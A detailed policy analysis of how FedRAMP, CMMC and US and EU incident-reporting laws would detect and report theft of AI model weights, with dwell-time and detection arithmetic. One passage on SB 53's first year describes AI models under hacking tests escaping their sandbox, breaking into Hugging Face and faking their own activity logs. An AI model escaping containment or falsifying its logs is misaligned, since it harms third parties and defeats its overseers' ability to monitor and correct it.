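The provider then has to keep checking that its systems behave as it claims, which FedRAMP calls persistent validation. FedRAMP distinguishes verification, which shows that a measure is in place, from validation, which shows that it works. For a firewall, the provider would verify that a rule exists to block certain traffic, then validate that the firewall blocks it. A vulnerability scan does neither for most controls, because it looks for flawed software.

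The evidence has to be in a form that software can read. The certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) require a Class C provider to have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator and to supply at least six months of results. A Class D provider needs four methods and 18 months of results. Class B providers need neither, although FedRAMP recommends one method per indicator. A long history makes it harder for a provider to clean up just before an assessment, because it would also have to falsify months of results. A service too new to have a history can still be certified if it has the measuring tools in place and agrees to meet the requirement.

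### Vulnerabilities and the time allowed to fix them

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) counts almost any weakness as a vulnerability, including an unpatched program, an out-of-date statement in the provider's security records, or a fault in the detection process itself. If an automated check stops running, the provider has to treat that as a problem to fix. This closes a gap in the older approach, where a scanner that skipped a machine might produce a shorter list of flaws.

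The recommended time for dealing with a vulnerability depends on how much harm it could do to agencies, whether attackers could probably exploit it, and whether they could reach it from the internet. For the most harmful vulnerabilities that are exploitable from the internet, providers have four days at Class B, two days at Class C and 12 hours at Class D. These times double if the vulnerability is reachable only from inside the network. Each period starts when the provider evaluates the vulnerability, not when it is discovered, and a provider can meet the deadline by reducing the possible harm without removing the vulnerability.

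This scale fits model weights badly. It measures harm to the agencies that use the service, so a flaw that exposed a developer's weights but no government data could receive a low rating. It also allows more time to address flaws reachable only from inside, which are the ones an insider would use. A certifier could adapt the scale by rating harm to the weights, but existing FedRAMP certificates are not based on such a rating.

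### The assessor's new job

On the 20x path, the assessor mainly judges the provider's checking programme. Under the pilot-era rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors were to examine whether the automated checks worked, whether anyone could interfere with them, and whether they covered every relevant part of the service. Assessors could not rely on screenshots or other static output unless they were testing the process that produced it. The current rules apply the main idea to both paths, with an instruction to examine measures at a technical level and read the underlying code where appropriate.

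Reading the script that checks every server is a better use of an assessor's time than sampling servers, because she can learn something about all of them. Her conclusion depends on the provider continuing to run the script she read. An administrator who can edit the script after she leaves could make every later check appear to pass, so the script's change history needs as much protection as the logs.

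Assessors also have less say in the outcome on the new 20x path. Agencies that sponsor a Rev5 certification still mostly rely on assessors for a complete recommendation, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. In the 20x pilots, assessors reported findings on each indicator, but FedRAMP barred them from recommending for or against the service as a whole and made that decision itself.

In September 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard* proposed an assessment every nine months at the Moderate level, limited to whatever had changed since the previous one. The final rules require an assessment only once a year, but it has to cover every indicator. The full yearly assessment is probably better for weights, since an attacker's changes would not appear on the provider's own list of changes.

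### How often the checks run

The vulnerability rules set these cycles for the two paths:

| Check | Class B (formerly Low) | Class C (formerly Moderate) | Class D (formerly High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks, 20x | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | No cycle set yet |
| Automated checks, Rev5 | Monthly (recommended) | Monthly | Monthly |
| Manual checks of people and procedures, both paths | Every 3 months | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
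| Search for weaknesses in systems likely to drift, both paths (recommended) | Monthly | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
| Search for weaknesses in samples of similar machines, both paths (recommended) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Daily |

These are maximum intervals, so a provider can check more often, but a short lapse can still fall between two checks. Class D, the highest class and the one that matters most for model weights, has no required 20x cycle. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot 20x Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027, so for now a developer seeking Class D has to use Rev5, which has monthly checks.

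The government receives general reports less often than the provider runs its checks. FedRAMP now generally uses "continuous monitoring" only for the work that providers and agencies do together, which has slowed from monthly to quarterly. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), the provider sends a summary every three months. At Classes C and D, the summary covers past and planned changes, weaknesses the provider has decided to accept, and reportable incidents or a statement that none occurred, and the provider must also hold a quarterly review meeting. Vulnerability reports are separate, and incidents have much shorter deadlines. Existing Rev5 providers have until October 2027 to finish moving to quarterly reporting.

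### The pilots

FedRAMP tested 20x before making it generally available. Phase One was a proof of concept for the indicators, and FedRAMP accepted submissions until 19 August 2025. Phase Two ran at the Moderate level from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. According to FedRAMP's (2026) recap, 14 submissions qualified. FedRAMP limited the first cohort to three participants, authorised their services on 6 March, and had authorised six more providers by 27 April.

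FedRAMP 20x has a very short record outside the pilots. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 31 August 2026 as the date Classes B and C would open to all applicants. FedRAMP's changelog (2026) records a 2 November post celebrating the first full Class C certification.

The recap reports that providers could fit automated checks into their existing tools, and that clear pass-or-fail criteria and machine-readable submissions made reviews faster. It also reports that assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, which is a serious gap because the system depends on their judgement of the checking programme. The participants were not typical, since FedRAMP admitted only providers that had passed Phase One, AI services it had prioritised, and a few critical kinds of service such as compliance tools. The pilot therefore shows that capable and willing companies can produce this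 evidence, but nobody tested whether their services became harder to break into.

### One safeguard on both paths

Suppose a Class C cloud service requires its administrators to log in with a hardware key as well as a password. On 2 March an engineer exempts one administrator's account to deal with an outage and forgets to remove the exemption.

On the Rev5 path, the relevant control is multifactor login for privileged accounts. The provider described it in the security plan, and the assessor tested it at the start. The March vulnerability scan would not normally flag the exemption, because no software is out of date. Under the old routine, agencies would receive an inventory and a list of weaknesses that did not include the exemption. The assessor tests this control every year and might find the exemption at her next visit if her sample included the account. The new rules require monthly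 automated checks of Rev5 services too, which should reveal the exemption sooner, in early April.

On the 20x path, phishing-resistant multifactor login had its own indicator during the pilots. The 2026 rules cover it under an indicator for passwordless login, which still allows a strong password with phishing-resistant multifactor login where passwordless login isn't feasible. The provider needs two automated ways to check this indicator. One script might read the settings of every administrator account, and another might search login records for administrators who logged in without a key. The first script should flag the exemption by 5 March. The provider then has to rate the weakness and deal with it, and the failure stays in the indicator's history.

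Agencies could see the failure in that history, and in a vulnerability report if it was likely to affect them. The quarterly summary would probably omit the failure if the provider had already fixed it and nobody had exploited it. Once a year the assessor would examine the scripts and check whether they covered every administrator.

Whether monitoring would detect the exemption depends largely on which measurements the provider picks. If it counted only how many administrators had registered a hardware key, the figure would stay at 100 per cent because the exempted account would still be included. The script that reads settings could also miss an insider who made the exemption on purpose and reversed it a day later. The login script would detect her only if she could not alter the login records, so the logs would again need protection.

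### Who runs the sensors, and who reads the results

On both paths, the provider collects nearly all the evidence between assessments. FedRAMP defended this in the September 2025 proposal, arguing that waiting for a separate team to audit engineers' changes takes too long and costs too much, and that checks belong in the tools engineers already use. The current vulnerability rules strongly discourage providers from letting an independent compliance branch run separate checks for FedRAMP, unless those checks draw directly on data from the teams that maintain the service.

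That argument is strong against honest mistakes, because the people who run a system usually know most about it, but much weaker against insiders, because the same engineers may maintain both the servers and the checks on them. FedRAMP relies on the yearly assessment and, at the higher classes, on several methods per indicator. Using several methods helps only if different people control them, and the rule on methods does not require that.

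Providers' freedom to choose measurements has also drawn criticism. *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers*, a commentary on the new vulnerability rules by the security firm Coalfire, reports critics' fear that providers will race to meet automation and reporting requirements without improving security much. FedRAMP responds by telling providers that they are competing to show agencies better measurements than their rivals. The pilot version of its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* also included a plan to score services automatically from their machine-readable data. Competition might work among cloud companies with many government customers, who can compare them and switch. It would do less to protect model weights, because customers cannot easily tell whether someone has copied a developer's weights, and scores based on different measurements would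 be hard to compare.

These checks also look mainly for weaknesses, not intruders. Someone who logs in with stolen or forged credentials, as the intruders in Microsoft's cloud did in 2023, may never exploit a flaw that a scanner recognises. FedRAMP's definition of vulnerability detection now includes threat intelligence, penetration tests and lessons from incidents, and its Class C and D control lists cover intrusion detection. These are improvements, but the fixed cycles in the table are still for checking the state of systems, so a provider could meet every one of them while an intruder with a valid account read files undisturbed.

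The evidence is also useful only if someone acts on it. Agencies must review each quarterly summary, but FedRAMP only recommends that they review vulnerability reports. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises most agencies to look only at overdue or accepted weaknesses above the two lowest harm ratings, and to let software filter the rest. This reduces officials' workload, but the provider assigns the ratings, so nobody in government may ever see a weakness that it rates too low. FedRAMP also asks providers to stagger their quarterly reports, because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm agencies.

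FedRAMP has been firmer about providers that fail to send evidence. In March 2026 FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed escalating penalties for providers that stay on monthly reporting. Each missed month would count as a failure. FedRAMP would notify all agencies at the first failure, publish a summary at the third and revoke the certification at the fifth, unless the provider had gone 12 months without a failure in between. CMMC has no equivalent, because contractors don't have to send the government any regular evidence beyond a yearly signature.

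The table compares CMMC Level 2 with both FedRAMP paths at Class C, under the new vulnerability rules.

| | CMMC Level 2 | FedRAMP Rev5, Class C | FedRAMP 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Assessment every three years and a signed affirmation every year | Automated checks monthly, manual checks every three months, outside assessment of some controls every year and of all within three years | Automated checks every three days, manual checks every three months, outside assessment of all indicators every year |
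| Who collects the evidence | The company itself, or an outside assessor where the contract requires one (suspended since July 2026) | The provider, with an outside assessor once a year | The provider's automated tools, which an outside assessor examines once a year |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and tests of 110 requirements | Vulnerability reports, the assessor's findings and, as the new rules take effect, quarterly summaries | At least six months of machine-readable results, vulnerability reports, quarterly summaries and the assessor's findings |
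| Consequence of failure | No contract, loss of CMMC status, or a fraud case over a false statement | Corrective action plan, then suspension or loss of an agency's authorisation, or loss of certification | Corrective action plan, then loss of certification |

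## What does a duty to report incidents add?

CMMC and FedRAMP mostly collect evidence about safeguards. An incident report is evidence about an attack, so it bears more directly on whether anyone has taken the weights. But an organisation can report only the attacks it has noticed.

### From theft to response

A theft must pass through several steps before a report of it is useful. The shares below are invented, and each is a fraction of the thefts that passed the previous step.

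| Step | Share that passes | Thefts left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the theft | 0.4 | 40 |
| It recognises that the law requires a report | 0.8 | 32 |
| It files the report | 0.9 | 29 |
| An authority acts in time to be useful | 0.5 | 14 |

The government hears about 29 thefts in 100, because 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.29. If heavier penalties made every developer file every report it knew it owed, the figure would rise only to 32. Doubling developers' detection rate would raise it to 58.

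By the same arithmetic, a year without reports proves little. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone stole a developer's weights this year. If 29 per cent of thefts lead to a report, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 7 per cent. If 90 per cent of thefts led to a report, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. For a state attacker whom developers detect only one time in twenty, it would fall only from 10 per cent to 9.7.

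An authority that learns of a theft can warn other developers who use the same vulnerable product, try to find out who has the model, and prepare for its misuse, though it cannot revoke the stolen copy. These measures work better if taken within days rather than months.

### Defence contractors and cloud providers

The contract clause *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) sets a low threshold for reporting by US defence contractors. Its definition of a cyber incident includes anything done through a computer network that has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information in it, so nobody has to prove a theft or an injury.

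The contractor first searches for signs that the intruder reached defence information, including on other machines the intruder may have used. It must report to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center. It then keeps images (exact copies) of the affected systems, and the relevant traffic records, for at least 90 days after the report. If the department asks, the contractor must also hand over any information or equipment needed for forensic analysis.

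Those images make this duty much stronger than a duty only to send a message, because government investigators can use them to check the contractor's account. But the images preserve only what remains at the time of discovery, so they will show little if the intruder left long before and the logs from that period are gone.

Few AI developers would have to file such a report about their weights. The clause covers protected defence information that a contractor handles for a contract, so it might cover a model trained for a weapons programme but would not cover a commercial chatbot. The definition of an incident also requires the use of a computer network, so it might not include an employee carrying a disk out of the building.

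FedRAMP has required much faster reporting. Its incident procedures before the 2026 rulebook gave a cloud provider one hour after identifying a suspected or confirmed incident to notify affected agencies and CISA. A statement in the quarterly summary that no reportable incident occurred is more useful than silence, because if it is a lie, an investigator can later show that. But the duty covers only the certified service, so it would not apply to a theft from a training cluster outside that service.

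A third duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. The duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. Under the proposed rule, reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality, which would probably cover the theft of a large developer's weights.

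### California's law and a theft that has injured nobody

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

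The law therefore does not require a developer to report a theft that has not yet injured anyone. Suppose an engineer discovers in March that someone copied the weights to a server abroad in January. The developer does not have to report it. In September, criminals use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The 15 days start only when the developer discovers that the theft resulted in a death, and the developer may never learn which model the criminals used. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the weights and used them quietly for its own research, the duty might never arise.

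The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. On the plain wording, a theft is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. So a developer could be certain that the thief was planning an attack and still have no duty to report the theft.

SB 53 does address weight security in another way. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights, and they must follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whether the developer broke its own framework, lied about complying with it or failed to report an incident. So even a theft that did not have to be reported might expose a violation, if the attorney general heard about it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too,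 but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

The final amendments added the injury condition, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum summary. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes late changes that narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A spokesperson for the emergency office has since defended a narrow scope, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable argument for excluding a stolen laptop but a poor one for excluding the theft of a frontier model, which would be rare and which the state could hardly do anything about after the injury.

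### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York's original RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to report such a theft even if no one had been hurt. The replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead uses California's injury condition word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according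 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York did keep a better deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, so the developer cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it require reports of thefts that cause no injury, even without a new law. Developers would probably dispute its power to do so.

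Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists "certain unauthorized access" to weights among the incidents that developers must report there. The law also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance from January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could compare a developer's internal incident records with the reports it filed, which would test the third step in the chain.

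Of these AI rules, only the European Union's clearly covers the theft itself. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches, where "self" refers to a model that copies itself out. The deadline for reporting such breaches to the European Commission's AI Office is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. The code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the binding law behind it, the EU AI Act. That law requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't name weight theft. The code also leaves open the criteria for reporting, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, so a developer might argue that a partial or failed copy was not serious.

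| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft covered | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 5 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
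| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | None for leaving the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and about $300 million in the European Union. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU rules on 2 August 2026.

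The authorities would also receive very different evidence under SB 53 than under the defence clause. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Unlike the defence clause, SB 53 does not provide for preserved images or forensic access, so the state would largely have to rely on the developer's account. The state may pass a report to the federal government, which has most of the expertise on foreign intelligence services, but it does not have to.

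### What the first year showed

The first major test of SB 53 was a break-in by AI models, not a theft of weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and the models had faked parts of their own activity logs.

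At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. The case suggests that the early steps in the chain can be weak even at a leading developer. The victim in this case also had strong reasons to disclose it, whereas a developer whose weights have been stolen may be the only party besides the thief who knows.

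On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the proposal would add a category for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights, although the company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said the proposal could also hold back competitors. The legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as something California needed to fix.

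The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. California's emergency office must produce its first anonymised summary in 2027, and New York's office follows a year later.

Federal law could still displace these duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG (2026) warned in August that the laws might face challenges under a presidential executive order. California and New York both let their agencies accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if it is at least as strict as their own. OpenAI has said several proposals are taking shape in Congress. The effect of a federal rule would depend largely on whether it made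 weight theft reportable only when it led to injury, as California and New York do, or made the theft itself reportable, as Anthropic's policy framework does.

### Does the threat of punishment discourage looking?

A developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, so it can avoid the duty by not looking very hard. Better detection brings more reports, and with them lawsuits, lost customers and questions about whether the developer followed its own security framework. A developer that doesn't notice a theft of its weights avoids these consequences unless someone else discovers it.

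The objection is stronger against some penalties than others. A developer that always reports known thefts would never be fined for concealing one, so such a fine gives it little reason to avoid looking. Punishing a developer for having its weights stolen might discourage it from looking. Developers also have their own reasons to look, since an undiscovered intruder can come back for the next model. But their interest in finding thefts is weaker than the public's, because they don't bear most of the harm a stolen model could do.

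One remedy is to require detection separately and measure it. Defence contractors already have a duty to monitor their networks as well as to report incidents. An AI developer could go further and have authorised testers try to copy the weights without warning the security staff. If staff noticed eight of 20 attempts, the first share in the chain would be about 0.4, although with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.64. That figure would apply only to those testers, and staff would presumably notice a state's best team less often.

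Safe harbours are legal protections that make it less risky to report an incident. *Subpart 204.73*, the defence department's policy behind its reporting clause, bars officials from treating a reported incident as proof, by itself, that the contractor's security was inadequate. CIRCIA generally bars regulators from using a company's report to punish it. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but offers no such immunity. The defence version seems better suited to protecting weights, because it protects the act of reporting while leaving the department free to investigate negligence. A broader immunity would let a careless developer avoid the consequences of its negligence by reporting the incident.

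Whistleblowers can help when a developer has noticed a theft and chosen not to report it. SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists this whistleblower protection among the differences between SB 53 and New York's law. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments reduced the number who qualify. A storage engineer who noticed an unexplained copy of the weights might therefore not be protected.

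Another problem is that SB 53 would protect the engineer only if her disclosure was about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A developer doesn't violate the reporting duty by keeping quiet about a theft that injures no one, so she would have to show the danger or point to a promise in the developer's framework that it broke. California's general whistleblower law still applies to her. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

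Aviation regulators get people to report problems before anyone is hurt. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, recommended a reporting system for AI, and the law firm Farella Braun + Martel compared the idea with registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

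For model weights, a near miss might be a large transfer that the outflow cap stopped, or an administrator found to have access she should not have had. Such events should be far more common than thefts, so an absence of reports would be informative. If similar developers reported an average of three a year, an equally watchful developer would report none in only about 5 per cent of years. A second year without reports would be a good reason to send someone to test the developer's detection.

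The comparison with aviation is limited because attackers, unlike bad weather, can learn from incident reports and adapt. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of the attempts developers had caught could infer which methods they had missed. The receiving agency would therefore have to protect the reports almost as carefully as the weights. Near-miss reports also come from people who want the system to work, so an insider preparing a theft would not report her own actions.

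## How long could a theft go unseen under each model?

A developer can report a theft only after discovering it. The time between an intruder's entry and discovery, known as dwell time, depends on how often somebody searches for intruders and how likely each search is to find one.

### Frequent weak checks and rare strong ones

Suppose that checks come every T months, and that each has a probability p of finding an intruder who is already inside. An intruder who enters at a random moment waits half an interval, on average, for the first check. Finding the intruder takes 1/p checks on average. All but the last of these fail, and each failure adds another T months. The average dwell time is therefore:

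T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If an assessor visits every three years (T = 36) and never misses an intruder, the average time to detection is 18 months. If each visit finds only 30 per cent of intruders, the average rises to 102 months, or eight and a half years.

| Chance that one check finds the intruder | Check every three years | Monthly check | Weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 months | 15 days | 3.5 days |
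| 30% | 8.5 years | 2.8 months | 20 days |
| 5% | 58.5 years | 19.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1% | About 300 years | 8.3 years | 23 months |

If a monthly check and a three-yearly visit are equally likely to find an intruder, the monthly check cuts the average dwell time by a factor of 36. To match the average dwell time of a three-yearly visit that finds every intruder present, a monthly check needs to find only 5.4 per cent of them each time, and a weekly check only 1.3 per cent. If the visit finds 30 per cent, a monthly check can match it by finding just under 1 per cent.

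Two inspection schedules can allow intruders the same average time undetected but have different worst cases. If a visit every three years finds every intruder, none lasts longer than 36 months. If a monthly check finds 5.4 per cent of the intruders present each time, half are gone in about a year, but about 14 per cent are still there after three years.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar trade-off. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) calculated how long an illegal activity at a nuclear site would last before inspectors found it. This time depended on the number of inspections a year and the chance that each one missed the activity. An authority could choose an acceptable detection time, then achieve it with a few thorough inspections or many weaker ones.

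The table makes both CMMC and FedRAMP look better at detecting theft than they are, because their scheduled checks are designed mainly to find missing safeguards and weaknesses, not intruders. For an intruder with a valid login, p could be close to zero under either. Log reviews and deliberate hunts through the network could find such an intruder, but under both regimes the organisation mostly does these itself.

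### When every check misses the same intruder

The formula assumes that misses are independent, so an intruder missed by ten checks is as likely to be found by the eleventh as one who has just arrived. That is reasonable if an analyst reads a different random sample of the logs each time, but wrong if the intruder is on a machine that sends no logs.

Two developers might each run monthly checks that find 30 per cent of intruders on the first attempt. At the first developer, each check has a 30 per cent chance of finding each remaining intruder, regardless of earlier results. At the second, the checks find every intruder on machines with sensors and none elsewhere, and 30 per cent of intruders are on machines with sensors. After 12 checks, 1.4 per cent of intruders remain undetected at the first developer and 70 per cent at the second. Weekly checks would help the first developer but would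 still miss the 70 per cent at the second.

One round of adversarial testing would probably not tell the two developers apart, since staff at both would notice about 30 per cent of the simulated intrusions. The testers would have to repeat each intrusion several times to see the difference, because staff at the second developer would notice a given intrusion every time or not at all.

For an intruder in a blind spot, p is zero and the average dwell time has no limit, however small T is. Only a different kind of check can help. If an outside team searched the machines that have no sensors once a year, and each search found half of the intruders there, their average dwell time would fall to 12 × (2 − 0.5) = 18 months. A rare, thorough search can therefore be worth paying for even for a developer that already runs daily checks, provided it covers the blind spots of those checks.

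### Catching the thief before the copy is complete

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between an inspector who aims to detect a violation as early as possible and one who aims to detect it within a critical time, after which detection comes too late. For model weights, the critical time ends when the copy is complete, because the developer cannot undo it afterwards.

Copying S bits at B bits per second takes D = S/B seconds. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 1.9 days. At one megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

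Now suppose that the developer has the same chance of noticing the thief on every day of the copying. If λ is the detection rate per day and D is measured in days, the chance of noticing before the copy is complete is:

1 − e^(−λD)

The term e^(−λD) is the chance that the thief gets through all D days unseen. If detection takes 10 days on average, λ is 0.1, and the developer has about a 17 per cent chance of catching the 1.9-day copy in progress and a nearly 100 per cent chance of catching the 185-day copy.

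The result depends only on the product of λ and D, so slowing the outflow tenfold has the same effect as detecting intruders ten times faster. For most developers, capping the outflow is probably easier. RAND's higher security levels already call for limits on outgoing data, and this equivalence is a good reason to treat those limits as part of the detection system.

A cap also makes better monitoring more worthwhile. At one gigabit per second, the copy takes under four and a half hours. Cutting the average detection time from 10 days to five would raise the chance of catching it only from 1.8 to 3.6 per cent, which hardly justifies the expense. At 10 megabits per second, the same improvement would raise the chance from 84 to 98 per cent.

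The weak point in this argument is its assumption that λ is constant. A slow copy may be harder to notice on any given day, and *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes well-funded attackers who move slowly for that reason. If the daily chance of detection fell in proportion to the copying speed, a thief copying at one megabit per second would face a hundredth of the daily risk for a hundred times as many days. The overall chance of detection would stay at 17 per cent, so the cap would not help the developer.

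The chance of detection probably depends partly on copying speed. An alarm for large transfers would miss a slow copy, but a login from an unusual place is equally visible at any speed. A tight cap also makes full-speed copying hard to hide, because a thief who used all of a one-megabit allowance would crowd out legitimate traffic, and someone would presumably complain. Using only a tenth of it would stretch the copy to about five years, by which time the model would be obsolete. This protection requires the cap to cover every route out of the building, including disks carried out by hand.

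### How long real intruders stay

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

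The overall median mixes two kinds of attacker. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminal groups that aim for immediate impact, and espionage groups and insiders that aim to stay as long as possible. When most intrusions are short, the median is almost no guide to how long the others last. If 85 intrusions last 10 days each and 15 last 400 days, the median is 10 days and the mean is about 69. If the 15 long ones lasted ten years each, the median would still be 10 days.

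Ransomware also pulls the median dwell time down, because attackers who use it need the victim to know about them. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the attackers told the victim. A short dwell time in those cases reflects the attacker's timetable more than the defender's skill. A spy who has copied model weights has no reason to tell the victim. Across all cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent and heard from an outside party in 34 per cent.

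The data may omit the most patient attackers, because an intrusion has no recorded dwell time until it is found. For example, the 2025 figures exclude an intruder who entered in 2023 and will be discovered in 2029. Even the espionage median therefore probably underestimates the dwell time for all espionage.

A campaign that Google described in September 2025 gives a better idea of what a patient attacker can do. The attackers, whom Google suspects of links to China, installed a hidden remote-access program called BRICKSTORM at US law firms, software providers and technology companies. They went undetected for 393 days on average, according to *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). They put the program on network appliances that cannot run standard detection tools and that security teams often do not monitor or even list in their inventories. The formula does not hold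 when there is a blind spot of this kind.

If each victim had run independent monthly checks, an average of 393 days undetected would imply that each check had about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding the intruder. If that chance had been 30 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the intruders would have gone undetected that long.

A three-yearly assessment would often have missed these intrusions. A 393-day intrusion that starts at a random time has a 64 per cent chance of beginning and ending between two visits. An assessor who arrived afterwards would need old logs to find any trace of it, and in many of the BRICKSTORM cases the logs from the start of the intrusion had already expired. With the 90-day retention period that Mandiant describes as standard, a three-yearly assessor can examine logs from only the most recent 8 per cent of the time since the last visit, while a monthly reviewer sees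 each day's logs about three times. Any regime with long intervals would need to require logs to be kept for at least as long as the interval between visits.

Some intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, appear to have lasted much longer. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports signs that the group kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. At one victim, it probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years, which suggests that it kept returning to refresh its access. Five years would span one or two three-yearly assessments, or 60 monthly checks. If each monthly check had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting an intruder, the intruder would survive all 60 about once in two billion attempts, so these victims must have checked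 very little or used checks that kept missing the same thing.

Volt Typhoon is weaker evidence about AI developers than the five-year figure suggests. Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security, and CISA judges that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, not to steal data. An intruder who only waits is harder to detect than one who copies terabytes. The case shows that a state is willing to stay in a network for years, but a leading AI developer should be able to detect an intruder better than a small water utility can.

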